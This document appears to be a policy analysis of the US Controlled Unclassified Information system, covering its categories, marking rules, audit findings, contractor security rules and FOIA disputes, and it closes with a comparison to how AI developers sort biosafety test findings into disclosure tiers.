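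In March 2026, the National Archives list had 126 entries in 20 subject groups. Nine were provisional and two were NATO markings, which leaves 115 ordinary categories. These include grand jury records, the locations of archaeological sites, pesticide surveys and information about mergers.

McNamara counted 107 markings in 2007, so the government now has about as many categories as it once had markings. The comparison is rough, because some of the old markings were near-duplicates and some of the new categories cover information that had no special marking before. Still, calling CUI "one category" is misleading, because it is a common label and set of default rules for more than 100 categories that different laws and policies created for different reasons.

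Of the 126 entries, 56 have a marking for CUI Specified, which means that at least one of the laws or policies behind each of them sets its own controls rather than relying only on the default rules. Some categories, such as health information, can be either Basic or Specified, depending on which law applies to the document. ISOO expected the "vast majority" of CUI to be Basic, and that may still be true of the number of documents.

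According to the change log in its *CUI Registry*, the National Archives abolished subcategories in April 2018 to simplify the system and added the nine provisional categories that September. In 2021 it reclassified Physical Security from Specified to Basic.

The legal basis for a category does not have to come from Congress. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for General Critical Infrastructure Information cites only a national security memorandum. Its description covers physical or virtual systems so vital that their loss could have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or the environment in any part of the country. An official could fit a great many documents under that description. Requiring a legal basis stops an agency from inventing a category without outside authority, but does not guarantee that the category will be narrow.

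### Marking one document under all three systems

Suppose that DHS writes a report on how terrorists could attack a particular chemical plant, drawing on security information that the plant's owner supplied.

Before the 2008 memorandum, DHS would have marked the report "Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information" and added a warning that its regulation requires. The warning, which the Department of Defense reproduces in its guide to CUI, prohibits disclosing the report to anyone without a "need to know", mentions civil penalties for unauthorized release, and requires courts to treat the unclassified information as classified.

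Under the 2008 design, this was one of the four exceptions, but DHS would still have put a CUI marking first. It would have chosen the safeguarding level that best matched the regulation, probably the enhanced one. The top of the page would have read "Controlled Enhanced with Specified Dissemination", followed by the old marking. The sharing instructions would have stated the "need to know" requirement. A police officer who had never heard of the chemical program could have learned from the first line that the report needed special care.

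Under the 2016 rule, the banner at the top of the page has up to three parts. A training presentation by ISOO (2021) lists them in order as the control marking, the category and any limit on dissemination, separated by double slashes. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for this type of information gives the banner for a report controlled under the chemical regulation as "CUI//SP-CVI", where "SP" stands for Specified and "CVI" for the category. DHS must also identify itself as the agency that designated the information, which documents usually didn't show before CUI. The warning is still required, but it must appear outside the banner.

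For this report, then, the reform changed the label much more than the protection. The same regulation governed who could see it in all three cases. The change is greater for an ordinary document, such as a general DHS memo on protecting power lines from terrorists:

| System | Report on the chemical plant | Memo on power lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2008 | Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | For Official Use Only, or another label of the agency's choice |
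| 2008 design | Controlled Enhanced with Specified Dissemination, followed by the old marking | Controlled with Standard Dissemination |
| 2016 rule | CUI//SP-CVI | CUI |

Before 2008, the memo's recipient would have had to find out what DHS meant by FOUO. Under the 2016 rule, the same default protections apply whichever agency sent it. But DHS can mark the memo only if a category covers it, such as General Critical Infrastructure Information.

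However, a disadvantage of the short marking is that it omits the category. An agency may write "CUI//CRIT" to show that the memo concerns critical infrastructure, but for CUI Basic the rule requires only "CUI". That is enough for someone who needs to know how to store the memo, but anyone who suspects that it should not be CUI would first have to find out which category DHS had in mind.

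## What agencies and contractors did with the single category

The 2016 rule gave every agency the same instructions for marking documents, but many agencies took years to adopt them. Auditors have since found many documents that lacked required marks, but they have rarely checked for unnecessary ones.

### Missed deadlines

Under President Bush's plan, agencies would have finished the change by May 2013, but the detailed rule took effect only in November 2016, six months after the Task Force's target date for even the four excepted programs. In 2020 ISOO set new deadlines. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives the position of 82 agencies at the end of September 2024:

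| Requirement | Deadline | Complete | In progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A CUI policy | December 31, 2020 | 50% | 45% |
| Physical safeguards | December 31, 2021 | 51% | 44% |
| Computer security | December 31, 2021 | 41% | 54% |

The other 5% were four small agencies. Two of them, including the Commission of Fine Arts, had not started, and two did not report.

These percentages count every agency equally, so the Marine Mammal Commission has as much weight as the Defense Department. The cabinet departments had done better on policy, with 11 of the 15 finished, but only five had completed their computer security. The National Archives, which runs the program through ISOO, had not finished its own policy. Some agencies gave ISOO distant target dates. The Department of the Interior expected to finish its physical safeguards in 2031, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence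 expected to have a policy at the end of 2029.

Agencies report their own progress, and their reports are hard to reconcile. According to ISOO's *2021 Annual Report to The President* (2022), more than 95% of agencies had completed a policy or would do so by September 2022. But a year after that date, ISOO (2024) found that only 40 of 81 agencies had completed one. The Department of Agriculture, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Office of Personnel Management were listed as complete in the 2022 report but incomplete in the 2025 one. About 65% of agencies had reportedly met the safeguarding requirements by 2022, which is more than either safeguarding figure in the table. Agencies probably did not remove safeguards in the meantime, so either some of the early reports were too optimistic or ISOO changed what it counted.

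The COVID-19 pandemic caused some of the delay. Funding was also a problem. Agencies were supposed to include CUI in their budget requests, but in 2022 ISOO complained that many still did not. The work was also complicated because Congress and agencies had written the laws and regulations behind the categories over decades, without a common framework in mind, and ISOO was still trying to get agencies to align them.

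In June 2022 the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, gave agencies a new reason to wait by starting a review that could have led to revising or replacing Obama's order. Many agencies paused or slowed their work in case the rules changed. The following month, ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, warned the president that unless agencies fully carried out the program, they would return to the "Wild West" of separate rules that had preceded it. In April 2024 ISOO was still waiting for new policies. In 2025 it reported that the review had identified some improvements but produced no new policies. The review may well have set the program back more than it helped.

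### Missing marks and wrong marks

An agency can complete a policy that its employees do not follow. ISOO's table does not cover training or self-inspection. The best evidence on how people mark documents comes from the Defense Department (DoD), which had told ISOO it had met all three requirements.

People can mark CUI incorrectly by leaving the marking off, using an outdated or incomplete one, or adding a limit on sharing without good reason. Marking a document that does not qualify as CUI is a separate mistake.

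The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) mainly checked for missing markings. The Senate Armed Services Committee had directed the audit. Nine military organizations supplied 5,527 documents that they said contained CUI, and auditors examined 300 of them. The auditors also checked e-mails and the records of three contractors.

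The auditors checked each document for "CUI" at the top and bottom and for a "designation indicator" on the first page. This block of text lists the office that designated the information as CUI, the category, any limit on sharing and a contact. DoD requires it even for CUI Basic, so a reader who doubts a marking should be able to see which category supposedly justifies it.

| Sample | Number | No "CUI" at top and bottom | No designation indicator |
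| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoD documents | 300 | 46% | 48% |
| DoD e-mails | 31 | 87% | 42% |
| Contractor documents | 103 | 3% | 1% |
| Contractor e-mails | 20 | 10% | 5% |

The contractors did much better, though there were only three of them and the government had supplied 39 of their 103 documents. The e-mail samples are too small to conclude much from.

Three of the nine organizations account for most of the 46% figure. An Army support command, a Navy carrier strike group and an Air Force intelligence wing produced 109 of the 139 documents without "CUI" at the top and bottom. The Army command failed on all 44 of its documents. Officials at all three organizations partly blamed databases and templates that still inserted the old FOUO marking. One Army system offered only "Unclassified" and FOUO, so its users could not select CUI. At the other six organizations, the error rate was about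 17%. The sample was not statistical, so neither percentage is an estimate for the whole department.

Some officials gave the auditors explanations other than software, saying that staff forgot to mark documents or did not know that drafts written before a decision also needed marking. The auditors checked the training records of 372 people and found that 84 (23%) had no current certificate. Half of those 84 worked at US Space Command, which had no CUI program at the time.

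A later review, the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), focused on limits on sharing. It drew on more than 100 documents that officials had already collected during four evaluations of military aid to Ukraine. Officials grouped recurring documents together, leaving 40 types. Of these, 28 had no designation indicator or still used FOUO. The other 12 all carried a limit on sharing, and eight of those restricted access to federal employees or to federal employees and contractors.

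Under their official definitions, those two limits restrict a document to the executive branch and its contractors, which excludes Congress. A National Archives official told the 2023 auditors that nobody intended to exclude Congress. Jane Harman's committee faced a similar obstacle before CUI, when DHS refused to release its survey of radicalization.

DoD's guidance probably encouraged the habit. The mandatory training course listed "None" as an option but did not explain when to choose it, and another training aid left it out. DoD's website suggested that staff needed a limit only in special cases, but it also counted a missing limit as a marking error, so a line correctly left blank could be counted as an error. DoD agreed to make "None" the default.

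The department reported that fewer documents lacked a designation indicator than the inspector general had found. Its organizations reviewed about 48,000 documents from 2023 and 26,000 from 2024, and reported that the indicator was missing from 9% of the 2023 documents and 11% of the 2024 documents. The true rate is uncertain, because these organizations were checking their own work and the inspector general used small samples and, in 2026, documents from a single field. But even the department's own figures got worse. By January 2026, the department had not fully carried out seven of the eight recommendations that the DoD Inspector General made to its under secretary for intelligence and security in 2023.

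### Little evidence on over-marking

The 2023 auditors started with documents that officials had already identified as containing CUI. They checked whether these had the right marks, but not whether the information belonged in a CUI category. A document of public information would have passed if its header and designation indicator were correct.

The auditors had recommended software that would insert markings automatically. The deputy head of DoD's weapons testing office replied that DoD's guides on what to mark were inconsistent, and that unless officials fixed them first, staff might mark documents that did not need it. The DoD Inspector General agreed that the inconsistencies should be fixed first. Good software can spare staff from remembering how to format a header, but it can also make it easier to add unnecessary markings.

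The auditors also recommended that DoD's organizations test a sample of their CUI documents each year, and DoD agreed. The test again checks whether required markings are present, so if DoD follows that design, it will find missing markings but not unnecessary ones.

### One security standard for contractors

Agencies share a great deal of CUI with companies and universities, and the common label came with a common security standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, worked with ISOO on requirements for outside organizations that hold CUI. NIST published these requirements in *Special Publication 800-171*, and a standard clause in defense contracts requires contractors to meet them.

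With a single category, a company that works for five agencies can secure one system to one standard instead of trying to satisfy five. But a single standard also makes the label expensive. If an official marks a harmless report as CUI and sends it to a small engineering firm, the firm may have to pay to bring its computers up to the federal standard if it wants to keep the report, while the official's own office pays nothing extra.

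DoD found it hard to know whether contractors met the standard, so it created a program to check, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A phase due to start in November 2026 would have required many companies to get an outside assessor's approval to win new contracts involving CUI, but DoD paused it indefinitely in July 2026. The National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) stresses that the underlying security rules still apply. For now, companies mostly assess themselves, and the government assesses a few.

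Cost was the main complaint against the program, especially for small and medium-sized firms. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that DoD received over 1,100 responses to its request for contractors' views, and that more than half supported the pause and some reform. That is not surprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Outside assessors, who stood to lose business, worried about how the government would now verify compliance.

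Both sides have better arguments. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that an assessment records a company's security on one day, while threats keep changing. She also pointed out that the program focused on data and ignored the security of factory equipment. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) argues that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. Self-assessment does leave the government relying on companies' own word, which is the problem CMMC was supposed to solve.

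Contractors complained about marking as well as security. Davies's office wrote that industry and defense leaders had named the government's marking practices as a primary difficulty. They wanted program offices to mark documents consistently and publish clear guidance on common types of data. A company cannot sensibly decide which computers to secure until it knows which information is CUI.

### The acquisition rule

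Contractors for agencies other than the Defense Department have waited years for a uniform rule. Officials began work in 2016 on a clause for the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing. In August 2019 ISOO (2019) hoped to finish the requirements by the end of the fiscal year, about six weeks away. Work stopped that fall and did not resume until spring 2021. The clause was still unfinished in 2022, when Bradley compared the wait to the endless lawsuit in Dickens's *Bleak House*.

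The delay mattered because agencies kept imposing different requirements on their contractors. ISOO thought this put small businesses at a disadvantage and left gaps in security. Many contractors therefore still lacked the single set of rules that the category was meant to provide.

The government finally published a proposal in January 2025 and a revised version in June 2026. The revised version would cover every contract that involves CUI, including commercial ones, except purchases of ready-made products. Its main changes made it easier for contractors to report problems:

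| | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 8 hours | 72 hours |
| Suspected incidents | Contractors must report them | No such requirement |
| Improper handling | Contractors must report it | Only if it leads to something worse, such as an unauthorized disclosure |
| Security standard | NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2 | NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3 |
| Contractors' liability for incidents | Stated in the rule | Statement removed |

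Some companies still object to the deadline. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the longer deadline but wanted companies to report to one central office.

DoD still requires Revision 2 of the security standard. It has announced that it will move to the newer Revision 3 but has not said when. If the acquisition rule takes effect before that move, a company that works for both DoD and a civilian agency may temporarily have to meet two versions of what was meant to be one standard.

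The rule was still pending on October 7, 2026. Government contracts lawyers told Starks it could arrive by the end of the year.

### Telling contractors what CUI is

The proposal also responds to the contractors' most basic complaint. An unnamed industry source told Starks that many contractors "don't necessarily know exactly what CUI is", despite their best efforts, and that agencies do not always mark it clearly. Kyzer (2026), in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, writes that it is still unclear what companies must protect and who is responsible for identifying it.

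Under the proposed rule, the agency would answer both questions on a standard form attached to the contract. Contractors would have to protect only the CUI listed there, but they would have 72 hours to report any unmarked or mismarked CUI they came across.

This is probably the most useful part of the rule. A company that wrongly treats an unmarked technical report as CUI wastes some money and perhaps keeps the report from employees who could use it, but if it wrongly treats the report as ordinary, it may break its contract. A cautious company will therefore over-protect, and a reliable list would remove much of the reason for doing so.

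An official still has to fill in the form correctly. DoD already requires its offices to tell contractors about CUI when they award a contract, but contractors still complain that they cannot tell what counts as CUI. An official who is unsure about an item also has an incentive to list it, because the contractor pays to protect it. The form could reduce companies' guesswork and still leave too much information controlled.

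### ISOO's 2026 notices

On September 2, 2026, ISOO issued two notices that replaced much of its earlier guidance. Notice 2026-07 covers the whole program and rescinds the 2020 deadlines and the guidance on the White House review. It sets no new deadlines, so late agencies have no particular date to meet, although ISOO correctly says that Obama's order already required every agency to have a program.

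The notice fills some gaps. Besides requiring a date or event for lifting controls, it lists what an agency must explain to its main contractor on any contract that requires access to CUI. The agency must identify the specific government information that is CUI, give the contractor a process for deciding whether information the contractor creates is CUI, and explain how to challenge a marking and what the penalties for misuse are. ISOO's notices already bind agencies, so these requirements apply to them even without the acquisition rule, though contractors are bound only through their contracts.

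Agencies must also tell all authorized holders, including those at other agencies, the result of a challenge. Before this requirement, someone could win a challenge at one agency while people elsewhere kept restricting copies of the same document. But a challenge can be about a missing mark, so it can add restrictions as well as remove them.

Agencies must inspect their own programs at least once a year and report to ISOO on their progress, challenges and misuse. The rule counts both over-marking and careless disclosure as misuse, so a single total would not show whether an agency was restricting too much or too little. The reports could be valuable if agencies list the two separately.

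Notice 2026-08 concerns waivers. ISOO's list of notices shows that it replaced five documents from 2020. In a summary of the new notice, ISOO (2026) describes three kinds of waiver that the 2016 rule permits:

- An agency can leave some CUI unmarked while it stays within the agency.
- An agency can leave old markings on some existing material within the agency.
- An agency can depart from the requirements in exigent, or urgent, circumstances.

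Agencies have interpreted emergency waivers broadly. In May 2021, DoD used one to let four of its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, keep using FOUO on information they shared with other intelligence agencies and the congressional intelligence committees. The Director of National Intelligence had not yet issued guidance on CUI, and DoD did not want intelligence agencies to mark similar information differently. This was sensible, but waiting for another office's guidance is not an emergency in the usual sense. The Director's office later gave the end of 2029 as the date for its policy.

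ISOO says it will use agencies' annual reports to check that waivers meet the rule's narrow conditions. Strict enforcement of those conditions could end the old labels sooner, but intelligence agencies would then need another common marking until the guidance arrives.

### Unequal penalties

The penalties for protecting CUI too little are much clearer than those for restricting it too much. A contractor that fails to meet the security standard can lose the chance at new contracts. It can also be sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly false claims for government money. According to Starks, the government has increasingly used the act since 2022 against contractors with poor cybersecurity.

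The CMMC pause may make these suits more important. If a company can no longer show an outside assessor's approval, the government has to rely more on the company's own statements, and the threat of a suit gives the company a reason to be truthful. The proposed acquisition rule would no longer state contractors' liability for incidents, but lawyers expect that companies that ignore its security requirements could still be sued under the False Claims Act.

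An official who over-marks a report faces nothing comparable. Even if the agency can discipline the official, somebody would first have to notice the over-marking. A leak often produces a victim, an investigation or a news story, but a document that never reached someone who could have used it usually produces none of these. The proposed rule would require a contractor to report an unauthorized disclosure within three days but has no equivalent requirement for documents wrongly withheld.

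Agencies could include over-marking in their routine inspections and correct the offices where it is common. That would at least give managers a reason to care about it, without fining people for every unnecessary header. Penalties for honest mistakes, whether marking too much or too little, could leave employees afraid to make any decision.

### No measure of over-restriction

Nobody appears to have measured whether agencies restrict more or less unclassified information than they did before CUI. Neither the order nor the rule included the baseline the Task Force had proposed. ISOO's implementation figures cover policies and safeguards, so an agency could score perfectly on both while marking far too much information.

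Counting CUI markings would be difficult. ISOO spent years asking agencies how often their staff applied existing classification decisions to new documents. Some agencies asked employees to keep a tally for a week and extrapolated to the whole year. ISOO dropped the question in its 2021 collection because it could not get accurate figures. CUI markings would probably be harder to count, since far more employees can apply them.

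Even a count of marked documents would not show whether agencies were over-restricting information. An agency might mark more documents because it handled more medical records, or because its staff forgot to mark them less often. Fewer markings might mean less over-restriction or worse compliance. To tell which, reviewers would have to read a random sample of unclassified documents, both marked and unmarked, and decide whether each one belonged in a category. William Leonard's office had done something similar when it audited classification decisions.

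ISOO still inspects classified documents, but mainly for errors of form. In fiscal year 2024 it reviewed 161 documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common was a missing list of sources, but including one doesn't show that a document should be classified.

Reviewers may still be able to reconstruct a rough baseline. DoD does not require its staff to re-mark old FOUO documents, so many should still carry their original labels. Reviewers could sample documents from before 2008, decide which would qualify as CUI today, and compare the result with a sample of recent documents. The comparison would show whether requiring a legal basis had reduced over-marking, but not whether the laws themselves require too much secrecy.

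## The single category and public access to records

Under President Obama's 2010 order, a CUI marking has no effect on whether an agency must or may release a document. But in 2022 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office used CUI status to decide what to leave out of its public report. In 2026 the Defense Department asked Congress for a law that would make CUI status one of the conditions for refusing a FOIA request.

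### Why a marking is not a reason to withhold

In 2009 the Task Force found that people sometimes treated the old markings as an independent reason to keep documents from the public, Congress or the courts. This mistake was easy to make because only some markings were based on a statute that allowed agencies to withhold the information under FOIA, and the labels did not show which ones. Many had no such basis.

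The Task Force recommended that guidance and training make clear that CUI and FOIA were "entirely separate" (Recommendation 14). It also recommended that guidance rule out using a CUI marking to withhold information from Congress or the courts (Recommendation 19). It reasoned that Congress and the courts could not act as a check on the executive if the executive's own markings obstructed them. The two branches might still have to store marked documents securely and limit who saw them, as other recipients did.

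Obama made this advice binding. Section 2(b) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, provides that the "mere fact that information is designated as CUI" has no bearing on decisions under any law that requires disclosure or lets the agency choose whether to disclose.

The word "mere" is important because an agency may still be able to withhold a CUI document on other grounds. The statute behind the document's category may prohibit release, or the document may contain trade secrets. The agency has to rely on those grounds and not on the marking, and the same grounds can exempt an unmarked document.

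The Task Force was willing to let controls last ten years by default partly because they would not determine what the public could see.

The order, however, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a requester who is denied records has to sue under FOIA instead. A later president could rescind the order, and Congress could override it with a law.

### The weapons-testing reports

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. Its annual reports evaluate safety and performance, so they are a close government counterpart to the test results that AI developers hold. Since 1994, a director who sends Congress a classified report has also had to send an unclassified version.

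In December 2021 the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, announced that the next report would have two unclassified editions, a full one marked CUI for Congress and the department and a shorter one for the public. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021), O'Toole wanted to give Congress details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands". The department's lawyers had advised that the CUI edition would satisfy the requirement for an unclassified report. This was literally correct, because CUI is unclassified, but O'Toole acknowledged that it did not really meet the spirit of the law.

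The public edition appeared in January 2022 without some of the information on 22 programs. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022) lists the omissions, including these:

| Program | What only the CUI edition contained |
| --- | --- |
| CH-53K helicopter | All information on its performance |
| Ford-class aircraft carrier | How well its combat system detects, tracks and defeats threats |
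| Stryker armored vehicles | The assessment of their effectiveness |
| Army augmented-reality goggles | Details of their performance |
| MQ-8C drone | Details of delays to its shipboard testing |
| Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture | The full list of contractors |

An enemy could clearly use the information about the carrier's combat system, but the details of the drone's testing delays seem less useful.

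The military services, not the testing office, decided what was CUI, so the organizations buying the weapons controlled which of the testers' criticisms the public could read. O'Toole warned that the report would include some information for one program and omit it for another, so the services were evidently applying the same label by different standards.

Dan Grazier of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, accused the office of hiding unclassified information behind "a pseudo classification". *Coalition to Pentagon*, a joint letter published by the R Street Institute, argued that inconvenient information is not necessarily exploitable by an adversary.

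A single test result can be both embarrassing and sensitive. POGO obtained and published the CUI edition. According to Inside Defense, it showed that F-35 fighters were available only 61% of the time on average, below the Pentagon's goal. The figure was embarrassing, but it would also interest anyone estimating how many F-35s the United States could put in the air.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense secretary and the new director, Nickolas Guertin, that the restriction would be "abused to avoid disclosure of failures in our major weapons programs". In December 2022 Congress changed the law to require a director who submits a classified or CUI report to also submit a version that needs no safeguarding or dissemination controls, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) credits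 her with securing the legislation.

Only one report came out in two editions. In January 2023 Guertin published a single version, which he said complied with "both the spirit and letter" of the law. He still defended the earlier arrangement as a way to tell Congress and the department more. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023), the public could now read that most soldiers who wore the Army's goggles in a 2022 test reported at least one physical problem, such as headaches, nausea or eyestrain.

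Whether the two editions broke Obama's rule is debatable. Congress received the full report, as the Task Force would have wanted. Anyone could also have requested the CUI edition under FOIA, and the marking would not have been a valid reason to refuse. But the office had used CUI status to decide what to publish, which the rule was meant to prevent. Journalists who had been able to read these findings online would have had to request them, wait, and perhaps sue.

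### Removing the reports without a marking

On July 30, 2026, the testing office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. The department called this a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a department access card, and that an official justified the change by saying adversaries could use AI to profile vulnerabilities.

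This worry has some basis, since 25 years of findings may reveal more together than they do separately. But the reports had been public for years, and a foreign government that wanted them has probably kept copies. The department's removal was also incomplete. On August 17, anyone who had the addresses could still get the files from its website, and POGO has since posted links to them.

In August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to restore the reports and provide the analysis behind their removal. They noted in their letter that all the reports were unclassified (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

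POGO argues that the removal appears to violate federal law, because a separate statute requires the department to post its reports to Congress on a public website. The department may have a defense. The statute exempts reports with information that the secretary determines should not be public "in the interest of national security", according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the U.S. Code. That defense would be awkward for the reports since 2023, because Congress had required a version that needed no controls.

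The department did not need CUI to do any of this. After the September 11 attacks, years before CUI existed, it had also kept the testing reports off its website, although people could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favored putting the reports back online.

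### The proposed exemption

On June 25, 2026, the Defense Department asked Congress to add a section 130f to title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. The Department of Defense's *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act* sets out the text and the case for it. To withhold a record from a FOIA requester, the secretary would have to determine in writing that it met three conditions:

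1. The information is CUI, "properly designated" under Obama's order or a successor to it.
2. It is also "Department of Defense national security information". This means that disclosure would reveal vulnerabilities in defense operations or programs, and that exploiting them would probably cause significant disruption or damage.
3. The public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the harm to the department.

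A CUI marking alone would therefore not be enough to refuse a FOIA request, though some summaries suggest it would. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that opposes the proposal, writes that the department proposed "to exempt CUI from the FOIA". The summary of CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* also mentions only CUI. Opponents have pointed out that CUI includes safety reports on military housing and reviews of contractors' performance, but most of those records would not meet the second condition as written.

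The conditions are weaker than they look. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* notes that the secretary could personally designate information as both CUI and national security information. The proposal allows this even while someone is still creating the information. The word "properly" may not prevent abuse. Obama's order requires a legal basis, but section 130f would itself be a law, and the secretary could arguably cite it as that basis. If a future president replaced the order with one that defined CUI more broadly, the first condition would become easier to meet without any vote in Congress.

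The third condition concerns harm to the department, not to the country, and a tie would favor secrecy. An embarrassing report could harm the department in the ordinary sense of "harm". The Reporters Committee points out that the proposal lacks the classification system's ban on keeping information secret to avoid embarrassment and its expectation that secrecy will eventually end.

Test results fit these conditions better than housing reports do. If testers find that a helicopter's gearbox fails, they have found a vulnerability in a defense program, and the finding also reflects badly on the officials who bought the helicopter. The exemption could also limit online publication, because the department does not have to post reports containing information exempt from FOIA.

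The draft also lacks the express citation to Exemption 3 that a new withholding statute must include, so a requester could argue that it does not qualify. Congress could fix this by adding a few words.

### State records and the promise of transparency

Because of state public-records laws, the Army Corps of Engineers could only ask local emergency managers not to distribute its flood maps. Section 130f would override such laws by barring state and local governments from releasing information that the secretary had exempted in writing, or had only designated as both CUI and national security information.

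If someone requested designated information, the state or local government would have to notify the secretary and let the secretary decide whether to exempt it from disclosure. The proposal sets no deadline for that decision, so a designation could block release, at least for a time, without anyone weighing the public interest. This part of the proposal comes closest to making a label sufficient reason to withhold information.

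The department promises that each written determination would come with a statement of its basis, and that the public could obtain both "upon request". Opponents call this assurance "illusory", because people would have to file a second request to find out why the department had refused the first. The department could easily fix this by sending the statement with the refusal. Publishing all the statements would be better, because outsiders could then see how often the secretary used the power and for what.

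### Uniform protection and the coalition's reply

Laws let agencies withhold information in some CUI categories but not in others. The department's main argument is that a "more uniform protection" would reduce complexity and make its decisions more consistent.

Two documents that reveal equally serious weaknesses can indeed get different treatment, because Congress passed a secrecy law for one subject and not for the other. Section 130f would replace some of these differences with case-by-case judgments about the public interest, but those could be inconsistent too. The department could also become more consistent by releasing more information.

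On July 31 a coalition of more than 40 signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Sierra Club, urged Congress to reject the proposal. In their letter, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department’s proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026), they argue that the existing exemptions are enough, because the department can classify documents whose release would endanger national defense, and other exemptions already protect privacy, internal deliberations and information covered by specific secrecy laws. The coalition also objects that the secretary's discretion would replace independent review by the courts. Judges could probably still ask whether a record met the definitions, but they might be reluctant to second-guess the secretary's view of the public interest.

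Classifying more information, as suggested, would make it harder to share with people who lack security clearances, a problem the letter does not address. A base commander may need to tell local emergency managers, who may not have clearances, about a weakness in the base's water supply. CUI exists partly for this kind of sharing. The need to share seems a better argument for an exemption than uniformity, but it supports only a narrow exemption, and Congress has already passed one. Section 130e, which dates from 2011, lets the secretary withhold security information about the department's critical infrastructure after a similar written determination.

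It is unclear whether the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 will include section 130f. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), three weeks before the department's proposal, so supporters would probably have had to add the section later. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still writing to House and Senate committees about the bill (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The coalition says Congress has rejected similar proposals before, and it wants the committees that normally handle FOIA to consider this one.

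### What a common label makes easier

Before CUI, a legislator who wanted to exempt all of the government's sensitive unclassified records from FOIA would have had trouble defining them. A list of more than 100 markings would have been unwieldy, and agencies could have created new markings that it didn't cover. Exempting only the Defense Department's FOUO documents would have been close to circular, because the department based that label on FOIA's own exemptions.

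A legislator can now cover more than 100 categories at once by writing "controlled unclassified information" and citing Obama's order for the definition. Congress created many of those categories for narrow purposes, and in some cases it required agencies to protect the information without exempting it from FOIA. A single sentence in a new law could exempt all of them.

Section 130f's second condition would keep it from going that far. The first condition, that the information be CUI, adds little, because the secretary could designate almost anything that met the second condition as CUI. The familiar label may mainly make the exemption look more limited than it is.

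Congress could have passed a similar law under the old patchwork of markings. Section 130e uses the earlier collective name, "sensitive but unclassified" information, and does not mention CUI. The old name had no settled definition, so Congress had to describe the vulnerabilities the section covers. A common label makes a broad exemption easier to write, but a determined agency and a willing Congress could write one without it.

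A single label can also make it easier to require openness. Obama needed only one sentence to establish that a CUI marking has no bearing on decisions about disclosure. When the testing office found a gap between "classified" and "public", Congress closed it by adding "or controlled unclassified" to the law and requiring a version free of controls. Under the earlier patchwork, the wording would have had to cover FOUO and every other label the services might have used.

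## How AI developers sort safety findings into tiers

CUI gives US agencies one label and one set of default rules. AI developers have agreed on much less. Six of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has published preliminary guidelines for reporting one type of test and runs an agreement for sharing some information among its members. Otherwise each company decides what to publish, what to black out and who may read the original.

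### Three tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether a model could help someone create or use a biological threat. It assigns each part of a test report to an audience, and lets some parts move to a different audience depending on the results:

| Tier | Audience | Usually stays in this tier | Can move with the results |
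| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, general methods, participants' expertise, results on public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2: Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | In-depth methods | Full threat models, detailed analysis, techniques used to improve the model's performance |
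| 3: Private | Those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer and sometimes government agencies | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can troubleshoot laboratory work on a virus. It would publish the general design of the test, one sample question with the virus's name removed, the model's accuracy, and its judgment of the risk before and after safeguards. Other developers and trusted researchers could also see a full account of how someone might use the model in an attack, although the Forum would keep this account mostly private for the most severe threats. If the testers found a prompt that defeated the model's safeguards, only people who needed it to act would receive it.

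A report should normally name the model, unless doing so would direct people to one that is especially good at producing harmful information and has inadequate safeguards. The Forum gives conflicting advice about models that are already public. It recommends naming them so that outside experts can help fix the problem, but elsewhere recommends against naming any model with a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk.

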